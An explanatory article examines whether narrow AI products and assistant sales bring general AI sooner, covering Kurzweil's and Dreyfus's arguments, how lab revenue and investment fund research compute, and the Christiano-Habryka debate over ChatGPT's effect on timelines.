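# Do narrow AI products change when general AI arrives?

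## Background: narrow systems, general systems and what it means to change a date

Companies have sold artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, mostly as programs that do one job, such as playing chess, filtering spam or recognising speech. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they have also sold programs that will attempt almost any task a customer can describe. Over the same decades, some researchers have tried to build a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and they have never agreed on how the products affect that goal. Some hold that sales fund the research. Others think that products draw researchers away from it, that good products remove the need for such a machine, or that success on single tasks is irrelevant to building one. Part of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms, especially the habit of calling every assistant "narrow".

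### Narrow systems, general systems and assistants

A narrow system is an AI system built for one task or a small set of tasks. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who sold speech-recognition software, used "narrow AI" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) for software that performs, at human level or better, a useful, specific function that once took human intelligence. His examples include spam filters and programs that read electrocardiograms.

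A general system, also called "general AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), can do most intellectual work that people do. Kurzweil wrote of "strong AI", which The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) explains as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, a somewhat higher bar. A general model need only be one trained model that handles many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, and it may still fail at much of the work it attempts.

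An assistant product is any AI that a company sells to the public as a helper, regardless of how it works. The first Siri and ChatGPT both qualify, though they have little else in common.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow by design. It played chess, and users could not get it to do other tasks, such as translating a letter. Apple's Siri was also narrow when it first shipped on the iPhone in 2011, although it was conversational. It turned speech into text, sorted the request into one of a limited number of types, such as reminders, weather reports or restaurant bookings, and passed it to a service that programmers had written for that type.

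A company can also take a general model and sell it for one narrow use, such as drafting replies for an insurer's complaints desk. The model can still do many other things, but the instructions and code around it restrict the product to that use. Cotra and Narayanan discuss why firms do this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. An agent that books travel or drives a car fails in ways its makers did not foresee, and customers are reluctant to be test subjects, so the makers restrict what the agent does and write extra code for difficult cases.

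ChatGPT is a general model that OpenAI sells as a general helper. It and its rivals are general systems because of the models behind them, even though they answer questions in a chat window as older assistants did. This matters for the argument about dates because a firm that improves the model behind ChatGPT is already doing general research. Improvements to Deep Blue could help general research only indirectly, such as through a technique that other people reused.

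### Training, research compute and serving compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. It repeats this across huge amounts of text, images or sound. When training ends, the numbers stay fixed, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

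*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes how Kurzweil's team spent years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, using thousands of hours of recordings. A buyer could then download the finished patterns in seconds and run the program on their own machine. The seller of a large general model usually runs it for customers in a data centre, so every question occupies chips the seller has to own or rent. Computing power used this way is called serving compute, and engineers also call the work inference. Research compute is the computing power used to run experiments and train new models. Many chips can do either job, so a popular product can bring in money for research and also take up chips that research could use.

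### Changing a date

The time shift of a product is the difference between the date general AI arrives with that product and the date it would have arrived without it. If general AI arrives in 2035 and would otherwise have arrived in 2036, the product brought it forward by a year. Nobody can observe the second date, so forecasters have to estimate it. They can easily overlook that, without the product, the engineers would have taken other jobs, the investors would have put their money elsewhere, and the customers would have bought something else.

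Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would soon have done the same thing. The more replaceable an action is, the smaller the time shift it causes. Suppose a firm launches an AI product in March, six months ahead of a rival, and that having such a product on the market speeds up general research by a tenth, through the money and attention it attracts. Over five years, that adds up to six months of extra progress. Without the firm, the rival's launch in September would have started the same speed-up, so the March launch accounts for only a tenth of six months, or about eighteen days.

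That discount applies only to a single firm's product. If nobody could sell AI assistants, no rival would step in, and the full six months would count. So "Did ChatGPT bring general AI closer?" and "Did AI assistants bring general AI closer?" can have very different answers.

A product can also change what developers build the first general systems to do, and how those systems behave, without changing when they arrive. Much of the disagreement between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan was about this. Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that AI companies were making "minimum viable products" to keep investors interested while they pursued general AI. She worried that they would use their models mainly to speed up AI research, and that the public would then meet a system far more flexible than ChatGPT had prepared it for. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton,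 agreed about the strategy but thought the companies had been forced to do much more product work than they had hoped. He also expects much of the necessary learning to come from deploying systems in real organisations to do real tasks.

If Narayanan is right, products affect when general AI arrives as well as its character, because customers' use of them is a necessary part of the research. Cotra would prefer that developers need a great deal of real-world data, since harms would then appear first in smaller forms. Neither gives a figure for how much effort the companies spend on products.

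### Kurzweil's stepping-stone argument

Four positions recur in the dispute. Kurzweil held that each generation of products funds the next step. Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in general AI, argued that narrow commercial work diverts effort from it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed that a wide range of narrow services could make a single general agent unnecessary. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that success on narrow tasks is a step towards generality, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up his argument in 2021.

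Kurzweil's case rests on two feedback loops. First, engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, so better computers help them design still better ones. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into developing it, and competition between firms pushes them to keep improving it. Speech-recognition software, Kurzweil's own trade, is an example. In 1985 it cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2000 it cost $50, had a vocabulary of 100,000 words and could handle continuous speech.

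He also wrote the loops down as a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a dollar buys, and N the yearly spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that power per dollar is proportional to knowledge, V = aW, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing power people buy, dW/dt = bNV. Together these give

dW/dt = abNW

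so that knowledge grows by some percentage each year, and the percentage rises in step with spending. Kurzweil has spending grow exponentially too, and so the growth rate itself keeps climbing.

If general AI arrives when W reaches a certain level, these equations make the date depend on total spending up to then. A product that adds to that total brings the date forward by roughly the added amount divided by yearly spending at the time of arrival. An extra $10 billion would bring it forward by about a week if the field was by then spending $500 billion a year. In this model, an early product matters far more for the later spending it prompts than for its own revenue. But the model can't be used to test whether products prompt later spending, because Kurzweil assumes that N grows.

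Kurzweil's history also makes it harder to credit a particular product with progress. He plotted the computing power per $1,000 of 49 machines across the twentieth century and found a smooth, steepening curve, although rivalry and accident shaped every point on it. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued that the use of AI kept growing through the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when profits had failed to appear and many people dismissed the field. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes his 2001 essay as saying that it would take the repeal of capitalism to stop the trend. A curve that stays smooth whichever firm wins suggests that single products are highly replaceable, even if the market as a whole drives all the progress.

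Kurzweil also thought general AI would take more than narrow products. He expected narrow AI to "become less narrow" as engineers refined and combined their methods, but he gave the greatest weight to new insights from reverse-engineering the brain. His dates depend little on any product. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his reasoning, finds that his forecast of a technological singularity (a runaway acceleration of progress) around 2045 rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress, plus a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

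### The first-step fallacy

Kurzweil's "less narrow" assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one line, an assumption Dreyfus attacked. He called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that the earliest programs were already on a "continuum at the end of which is AI", and that every later improvement, even a trivial one, has moved the field further along it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gives three examples. Deep Blue was praised as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM called Watson a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a step toward general intelligence.

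The argument is that observers who see a program do something impressive in one area, and conclude that general AI is nearer, are assuming that the achievement lies on a path that leads all the way to general AI. The achievement itself is no evidence that it does. Calling it a first step assumes that further steps will reach the goal, but an obstacle that nobody has noticed may lie in between. The progress can be real even if general AI requires a different approach.

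Dreyfus held that the obstacle had always turned out to be common sense, and Mitchell gives a good historical example, the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules. The programs did well inside their field. They broke down in new situations because the specialists had been relying on background knowledge that they never thought to mention, and adding more rules of the same sort did not supply it.

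She found a similar weakness in the neural networks of her own day. They often learned shortcuts, statistical associations that gave right answers on the training material for the wrong reasons, and they often failed to apply what they had learned to new situations. She adds that people misjudge how hard tasks are for machines. Go is hard for humans, so a program that wins at Go looks like a major advance. Children can play charades, but the game requires language, acting and an understanding of other minds, and it was far beyond any machine in 2021.

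AI researchers accused Dreyfus of fallacies in return. Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a long memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Dreyfus's opponents could argue that failing to imagine how a program would work does not prove it impossible. That is a fair answer to anyone who says common sense will stop machines for good, but it does not address the narrower logical point that success in one area does not show that general intelligence is achievable.

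The stronger reply is that one trained model now covers many tasks, so GPT-3 does not belong beside Deep Blue in Mitchell's list of examples. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text of every kind, and the same model could translate, summarise and answer questions without a separate program for each. Its successors and their rivals have gone much further, and one model can now write software, work through mathematical problems, describe a photograph and hold a conversation. These models are still uneven in what they do well, so it would be premature to call them general systems, but it is no longer tenable to claim that this line of work has brought general AI no closer.

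Much of Dreyfus's argument survives this reply, though. Developers reached this breadth by training single models on very broad material, not by joining a chess program to a route planner and a spam filter. So there does seem to be a continuum from weaker general models to stronger ones, but that does not mean Deep Blue or the first Siri is on it. The fallacy does not establish whether a particular narrow system contributed a technique that general models later used. That depends on the system's history. The argument also concerns only technique. A narrow product that contributes no technique to general AI can still pay for chips, give engineers experience or attract investors to the field.

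## How product sales and investor enthusiasm pay for general research

Kurzweil's equations assume that spending on computing grows. The commercial explanation for that growth, at least since 2022, starts with a company releasing a product that sells well or astonishes people. The company's revenue rises, and so do forecasts of its future revenue. Investors and cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out computing power, commit capital because of those forecasts. The company spends the capital on chips, and its researchers get some of them.

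Any step between a popular product and faster progress toward general AI can fail. A product can be famous and earn almost nothing. Investors can decide that customers will leave or that rivals will take the profits. If chip factories are already at full capacity, extra money raises the price of chips before it raises the number made. A company short of chips may use them to serve customers instead of for research, and even a large increase in research compute may bring general AI only slightly sooner.

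### The boom after ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the clearest case of a product starting this chain. Chatbots soon had hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue. The AI sales of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, more than quadrupled in 2023, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. Nvidia's growth then settled at about 70% a year, so 2023 looks like a jump rather than part of an existing trend. By 2026 the world's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output.

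Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The last figure would supply about 1.5 million American homes. Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, by a factor of about 17 in two years, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

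Most of the new hardware went to users other than the five best-equipped AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI). Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. Its median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the running total. Google DeepMind alone could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, and the five developers' share rises to about half if installation takes six months. Smaller developers, cloud customers and systems for images, biology and robotics use the rest. If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, about half for research and half for serving users, their research took roughly a fifth of the AI computing power running in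 the world.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and adverts people see, also use a large share of AI compute. Of all narrow systems, they have perhaps done the most to pay for general research. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Outside analysts thought that in the middle of that year it split its chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI, meaning work on the most capable general models. The advertising business that the recommenders support also pays for Meta's general research. In late 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and offered top researchers enormous pay. Still, Meta had been selling adverts for many years before it turned sharply towards frontier AI, and it did so when it was trying to catch up with the makers of general models.

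### Demand-pull and its critics

Economists have argued since the 1960s about how far demand drives invention. Jacob Schmookler's *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) compared American patents with investment in railways and other industries over many decades. When an industry bought more equipment, inventors patented more improvements to that equipment, usually a little later. Industries that invested more also attracted more patents. Schmookler noted that inventors kept improving the horseshoe while horses were common, and lost interest when engines replaced them. He argued that invention costs money, and a bigger market is more likely to repay it. On this "demand-pull" view, popular AI assistants should lead to more of whatever research improves them.

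David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg attacked the evidence for demand-pull in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979). Many of the studies they reviewed had counted any recognised need as demand. People have endless needs, so a historian can find one behind every successful invention, but the need does not explain the invention's timing. Economists define demand more strictly, as the amounts people would buy at each price. A technical advance that makes a product cheaper or better will raise sales even if demand in this sense stays the same. Sales and innovation then rise together, although the innovation came first.

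This objection somewhat weakens the usual story about ChatGPT. People would have liked a machine that could answer almost any question long before 2022, but they only started using one when OpenAI had a good enough model. OpenAI had done the research behind that model with very little product revenue, so the surge in chip sales in 2023 was partly a result of earlier general research. The product still mattered because it showed investors what the research could earn, but the timing of the boom is not enough to determine how long they would have waited without the product.

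Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg modeled how a general-purpose technology and its applications spur each other's improvement in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Such a technology, like the steam engine or the semiconductor, has uses across the economy, keeps improving, and makes innovation more worthwhile for the industries that use it. Better chips make it profitable to invent more things that contain chips. Those inventions enlarge the market for chips, which makes it profitable to improve chips further. The loop tends to run too slowly, because inventors of chips and inventors of applications each bear the full cost of their own work but collect only part of the benefit. A large, dependable buyer can speed it up, as the American military did for early microelectronics.

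A recommender system, an image generator and a general model can all run on similar AI chips, so chip orders for any of them give designers a reason to improve the hardware. This suggests that a narrow product can help general research even if its owner spends nothing on general AI.

### How much of the compute reaches researchers

The best evidence on the last step, from chips to research, comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general models that it sells as assistants. In the statement, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic disclosed revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year and compute costs of $8.95 billion, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers.

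Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and serving users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* therefore estimates the research part by subtraction. After the cost of serving paying customers, and at most $640 million for free users, at least $5.93 billion is left for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, or about two thirds of the total.

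The best figures for OpenAI are older. Epoch AI estimated the company's 2024 spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI attributed $3 billion to training and $1.8 billion to serving. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, after spreading the actual cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two and doubled the amount, which brought research and training to about $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

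| Company and period | Revenue | All compute | Serving customers | Training and research | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $3.7bn | about $6.8bn | $1.8bn | about $5bn | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | $1.02bn | at least $1.20bn, with internal use | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29bn | $8.95bn | $2.38bn | at least $5.93bn, with internal use | Tom's Hardware |

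The Anthropic figures probably overstate research somewhat, because internal use includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work. Some of that use is research, though. According to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), Anthropic added a warning to its amended filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives a higher figure for research computing, $9.7 billion for the half-year, but this exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill, so it must include other costs.

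When sales of a general product pay for research compute, most of the money goes to finding out what works, and only a small part goes to training the models that customers buy. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

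Much of what a leading lab finds out this way also helps its rivals, who can read its papers, train on its models' answers or learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can therefore skip many experiments and spend more of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't settle the question.

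A company can also choose to delay a new model. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that Anthropic put off training a powerful one because of security concerns, even as it raced to meet growing demand for Claude.

### Customers' money and investors' money

OpenAI's sales did not cover its research in 2024. After paying to serve its customers, the company had about $1.9 billion of revenue left, but it spent roughly $5 billion on research compute. Investors had to cover the difference of more than $3 billion, plus other costs such as salaries and offices. The gap widened in 2025, when OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, which draws on accounts that reached the press. ChatGPT paid for OpenAI's research mainly by attracting investors who expected much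 larger sales.

At Anthropic, by contrast, customers were paying for most of the research by mid-2026. The company had raised $141.1 billion in total by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the newsletter thezvi, so it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) adds that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they consumed in the first half of 2026.

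Expectations mattered at Anthropic too, because it bought the capacity behind those results 12 to 18 months in advance, based on a forecast. It was then a much smaller business, with revenue of only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, and customers' payments covered the cost later. It is now making the same bet on a larger scale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and some of it running to 2045. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at the rate of its third quarter of 2026.

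Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into the company and Google about $23 billion. Both rent computing power to Anthropic and sell Claude to their own cloud customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Lenders also finance chips for Anthropic. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing most of the debt.

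Critics call such arrangements circular, because money goes into Anthropic as investment and comes back as rent. Researchers can still use the chips, so the circularity does not by itself weaken the case that products pay for research. But an investment from Amazon is poor evidence of what final customers want, since Amazon earns rent when Anthropic grows. Such arrangements also mean that a fall in customers' spending would hurt the investor, the company renting out the chips and the reseller at once, and these are often the same company.

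The amount of computing a dollar buys also varies. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion on capacity under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. That spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, although a $2 billion charge for matching donations also contributed. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

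When chips are this scarce, a lab with more money may just take them from another lab. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, from the Musk company that had built it to train its own general models. The deal gave Anthropic a great deal of compute without adding to the world's total. Sales revenue spent on compute brings general AI closer only if it leads someone to make more chips, or if the lab that gets the existing chips makes better use of them.

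### Business customers and consumers

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar kinds of model to different customers. About $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from organisations that pay according to use. *Meet the Father of Claude*, a company profile by the investment firm InterCapital, attributes about 85% of Anthropic's revenue to business customers of all kinds and says OpenAI's revenue comes mainly from consumers.

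The way consumers and businesses pay for AI suggests that businesses are readier to pay for frontier ability. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes pays a fixed monthly fee or nothing, and an older model will often do. A firm that has Claude write its software pays for all the text the model reads and writes, and gives it more work as it becomes more reliable. The growth in spending by existing customers fits this. A group that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026.

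The AI researcher Gabriel Petersson claimed in June 2026 that a consumer focus slows general AI. Some evidence supports this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to its early concentration on business customers. Consumers also bring in money that depends little on a model's ability, because advertisers pay for attention. OpenAI's advertising revenue from ChatGPT reached $3 billion a year in 2026. Serving free users takes compute too, which may partly explain why OpenAI used about half its compute for serving in 2025, while Anthropic needed at most 27% for paying customers in early 2026.

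But ChatGPT, a consumer product, set off the investment boom, and at the end of 2025 OpenAI still had nearly one and a half times Anthropic's computing power. Consumers also care about quality. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026 and stalled after the weaker reception of GPT-6.2, and both consumers and businesses spent less than the company had hoped. Petersson's claim is more persuasive as advice about where a lab should assign its next engineer than as an account of the past, because consumers' enthusiasm for ChatGPT brought in far more capital than their subscriptions did.

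### When sales disappoint

When OpenAI's revenue growth stalled that autumn, investors quickly became more reluctant to fund it. The company ended November with annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, of $50 billion. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. OpenAI reduced the size of its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was asking for. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a report that it was struggling to raise even the smaller sum of $20 billion.

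NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* links doubts about OpenAI's sales to doubts about future chip orders, because OpenAI is a major customer of Nvidia and of the cloud company Oracle. The news contributed to a fall in technology shares on December 4, when South Korea's main index dropped 5.2% and Japan's 2.7%. Investors had already grown more nervous about AI shares. After Anthropic listed its shares in November, they fell below the listing price at one point, though Hindustan Times puts them 45% above it by early December.

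Lower share prices do not by themselves reduce the number of chips researchers have, and investors' nervousness did not stop labs from raising new capital. Anthropic's November offering raised $81 billion, more than any previous public offering. Investors who had grown wary of OpenAI were still willing to back its closest rival. The date of general AI depends more on the field's total research budget than on how the labs divide it, so a sales problem that is serious for one company can have little effect on that date.

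Labs also have reserves. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. Landymore puts its operating loss for that quarter at $13.5 billion, so the reserve would last more than two years at the same rate even if the whole loss were cash spending. But its commitments total about $750 billion by the end of the decade, and it could not meet them without new capital or much higher sales.

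The contracts make the short-run effect on research hard to predict. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, by value, of the supply deals that Tully examined, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reviewed the filing, raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which would leave the company struggling to pay for what it has ordered. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that planning for tenfold annual growth and getting only fivefold would be enough to bankrupt the company. A milder shortfall could temporarily increase the compute available for research, because Anthropic would still have to pay for any chips its customers stopped using, and its researchers could use them instead. Research compute would shrink only later, once the company stopped signing new contracts or could no longer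 honour the old ones.

A wider slump would slow the growth of research without stopping it. Epoch AI points out that if the world's spending on AI hardware merely stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, chips would keep improving, and labs could train new models on a fixed amount of compute. The leading labs can also grow by taking a larger share of existing compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Until then, a lab can outgrow the market on investors'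 confidence and a larger share of existing chips. After that, its research compute would depend much more directly on how much people pay for AI of every kind.

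## How much a change in funding moves the date

The money that followed ChatGPT's release could have brought general AI forward by a few days or by more than a year. The size of the shift depends on how fast research spending was already growing, and on whether the new money raised spending once or made it grow faster from then on.

### The basic formula

Let R stand for research inputs, meaning the computing power, staff and other resources that labs put into general AI at a given moment. If inputs grow exponentially from today's level R₀, then after t years

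R(t) = R₀e^(gt)

where g is the continuous growth rate. For inputs that quadruple every year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Suppose that general AI arrives when inputs reach some fixed level, and that a successful product raises inputs by a fraction x from now until then. Labs then have (1 + x)R₀e^(gt) to work with, and they reach the required level earlier by

time shift = ln(1 + x)/g

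For a 5% increase in funding, ln(1.05) is 0.0488, and dividing by 1.39 gives 0.035 years, or 13 days. As long as the increase lasts, labs stay 13 days ahead of where they would otherwise be.

| Growth in inputs without the product | 2% more | 5% more | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 40 days | 98 days | 12.6 years |
| Twofold a year | 10 days | 26 days | 3.3 years |
| Fourfold a year | 5 days | 13 days | 1.7 years |
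| 11.5-fold a year | 3 days | 7 days | 11 months |

Extra money matters less when inputs are growing fast, because labs would soon have reached the same level without it. Fourfold growth is close to the historical rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) puts yearly growth in the compute used to train the most capable models at 4.1-fold. Spending accounts for roughly a threefold rise each year and better hardware for the rest. Better algorithms also make a given amount of compute go about 2.8 times as far each year. If that pace doesn't depend on spending, labs' effective inputs grow about 11.5-fold a year, and the last row of the table applies.

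If each extra unit of compute achieves less than the one before, general AI needs more inputs and is further away, but a 5% increase still saves 13 days. Other assumptions matter more. The formula assumes that the extra money buys the same mix of research as the rest, but money for an app that writes advertising copy may buy very little research on general AI. When chips are scarce, 5% more money also buys less than 5% more compute. Finally, the formula assumes that a lack of resources is what limits researchers. If they are waiting for a new idea, or for a training run that takes months however many chips they have, extra funding may save no time.

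The increase also has to last to move the date much. Suppose a product raises inputs by 5% for one year, after which they return to what they would have been without it, and general AI is due five years after the start of that year. If its arrival depends on the level of inputs at the time, the product has no effect. If it depends on the total research done so far, the extra work still counts, but inputs are by then a thousand times larger, so it saves less than an hour.

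Finally, the formula holds g fixed. This assumption is the most likely to fail for a very successful product, since rivals may respond by raising their own spending every year.

### Jumps and faster growth

If general AI needs inputs M times as large as today's, it arrives in ln(M)/g years, where g is the natural log of the yearly growth factor. If M is 1,000 and inputs grow fourfold a year, that takes 5.0 years. If a product raised growth to 4.4-fold a year, general AI would arrive nearly four months sooner. Threefold growth would delay it by 1.3 years, and twofold growth by 5 years.

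These shifts are also larger the more inputs general AI needs. If it needed a million times today's inputs, each shift would be twice as large, while a one-time increase of 5% would still bring the date forward by only 13 days. So people may agree about how much money a product brought in but disagree about its effect on the date, because they differ over whether it permanently raised the level of spending without changing its growth rate or made spending grow faster.

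### The argument over ChatGPT's release

The best-known attempt to estimate a single product's effect on the date came in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's launch. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by rewarding it for answers people are likely to prefer. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments.

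Habryka thought that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. He credited most of that effect to RLHF, which he saw as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano called the figure unreasonable because Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the success of earlier models had also affected investment. He argued that if each got this much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

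Habryka based his estimate on a guess that total investment in AI in 2023, including large companies' internal spending, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought this total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that products explained about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would account for $10 billion if it were responsible for only 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought plausible because it was by far the most successful AI product to date.

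Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He could accept that $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5% on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that this increase would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks if it lasted, and by less than a week if it affected a single year. The fourfold row of the table gives 5 to 13 days for a lasting increase, which is almost the same. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought general AI forward by one to four weeks overall, allowing for other effects.

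Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly towards general AI, so he weighted it at three to five times the average AI dollar. He had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on applications sped up general AI a tenth as much as a dollar of direct research, though he was very unsure of this. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies, and expected the increase in funding to lead to more investment in later years.

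With research inputs growing fourfold a year, it would take a lasting increase of about 3% to 11% in those inputs to move the date by Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would require an increase of 24% to 53%. His $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%. Weighting it by three to five raises that to 6% to 25%, which would move the date by about two to eight weeks. The rest of his estimate has to come from the race and the later investment.

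The starting total matters as much as the weighting. Another participant thought Habryka's figures for 2023 were too high and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion. Adding $10 billion to that is a 20% increase, for which the formula gives nearly seven weeks without any weighting.

Christiano partly withdrew his objection about adding up causes. The effects of separate causes can add up to more than 100%, even though their shares of the statistical variance add up to exactly 100%. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have moved it by $10 billion, because the squares of their effects add up to the square of $100 billion. Another commenter gave the example of a company whose two founders would each have failed alone. Each founder can truthfully say that the whole company resulted from their joining, so their claims add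 up to 200% of the company.

### Would something else have started the boom?

It was harder to settle what would have happened without ChatGPT or Christiano's work. Christiano argued that ChatGPT caused a sensation because language models had become much better than most people realised, and that the public would have found this out soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He also thought OpenAI would have built something equally good without his work, because John Schulman, whose team he believed had made ChatGPT, was already interested in both reinforcement learning and language models. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

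Habryka pointed out that for a long time after GPT-3, no other leading lab built its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He did not think Schulman was independent evidence either, since Schulman shared the safety concerns that had motivated the work and might have dropped it if persuaded that it sped up commercialisation.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so erratically that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while other commenters blamed its behaviour on poor training. Sydney repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not, so its failures could not show how well a model carefully trained to imitate good conversations would have worked.

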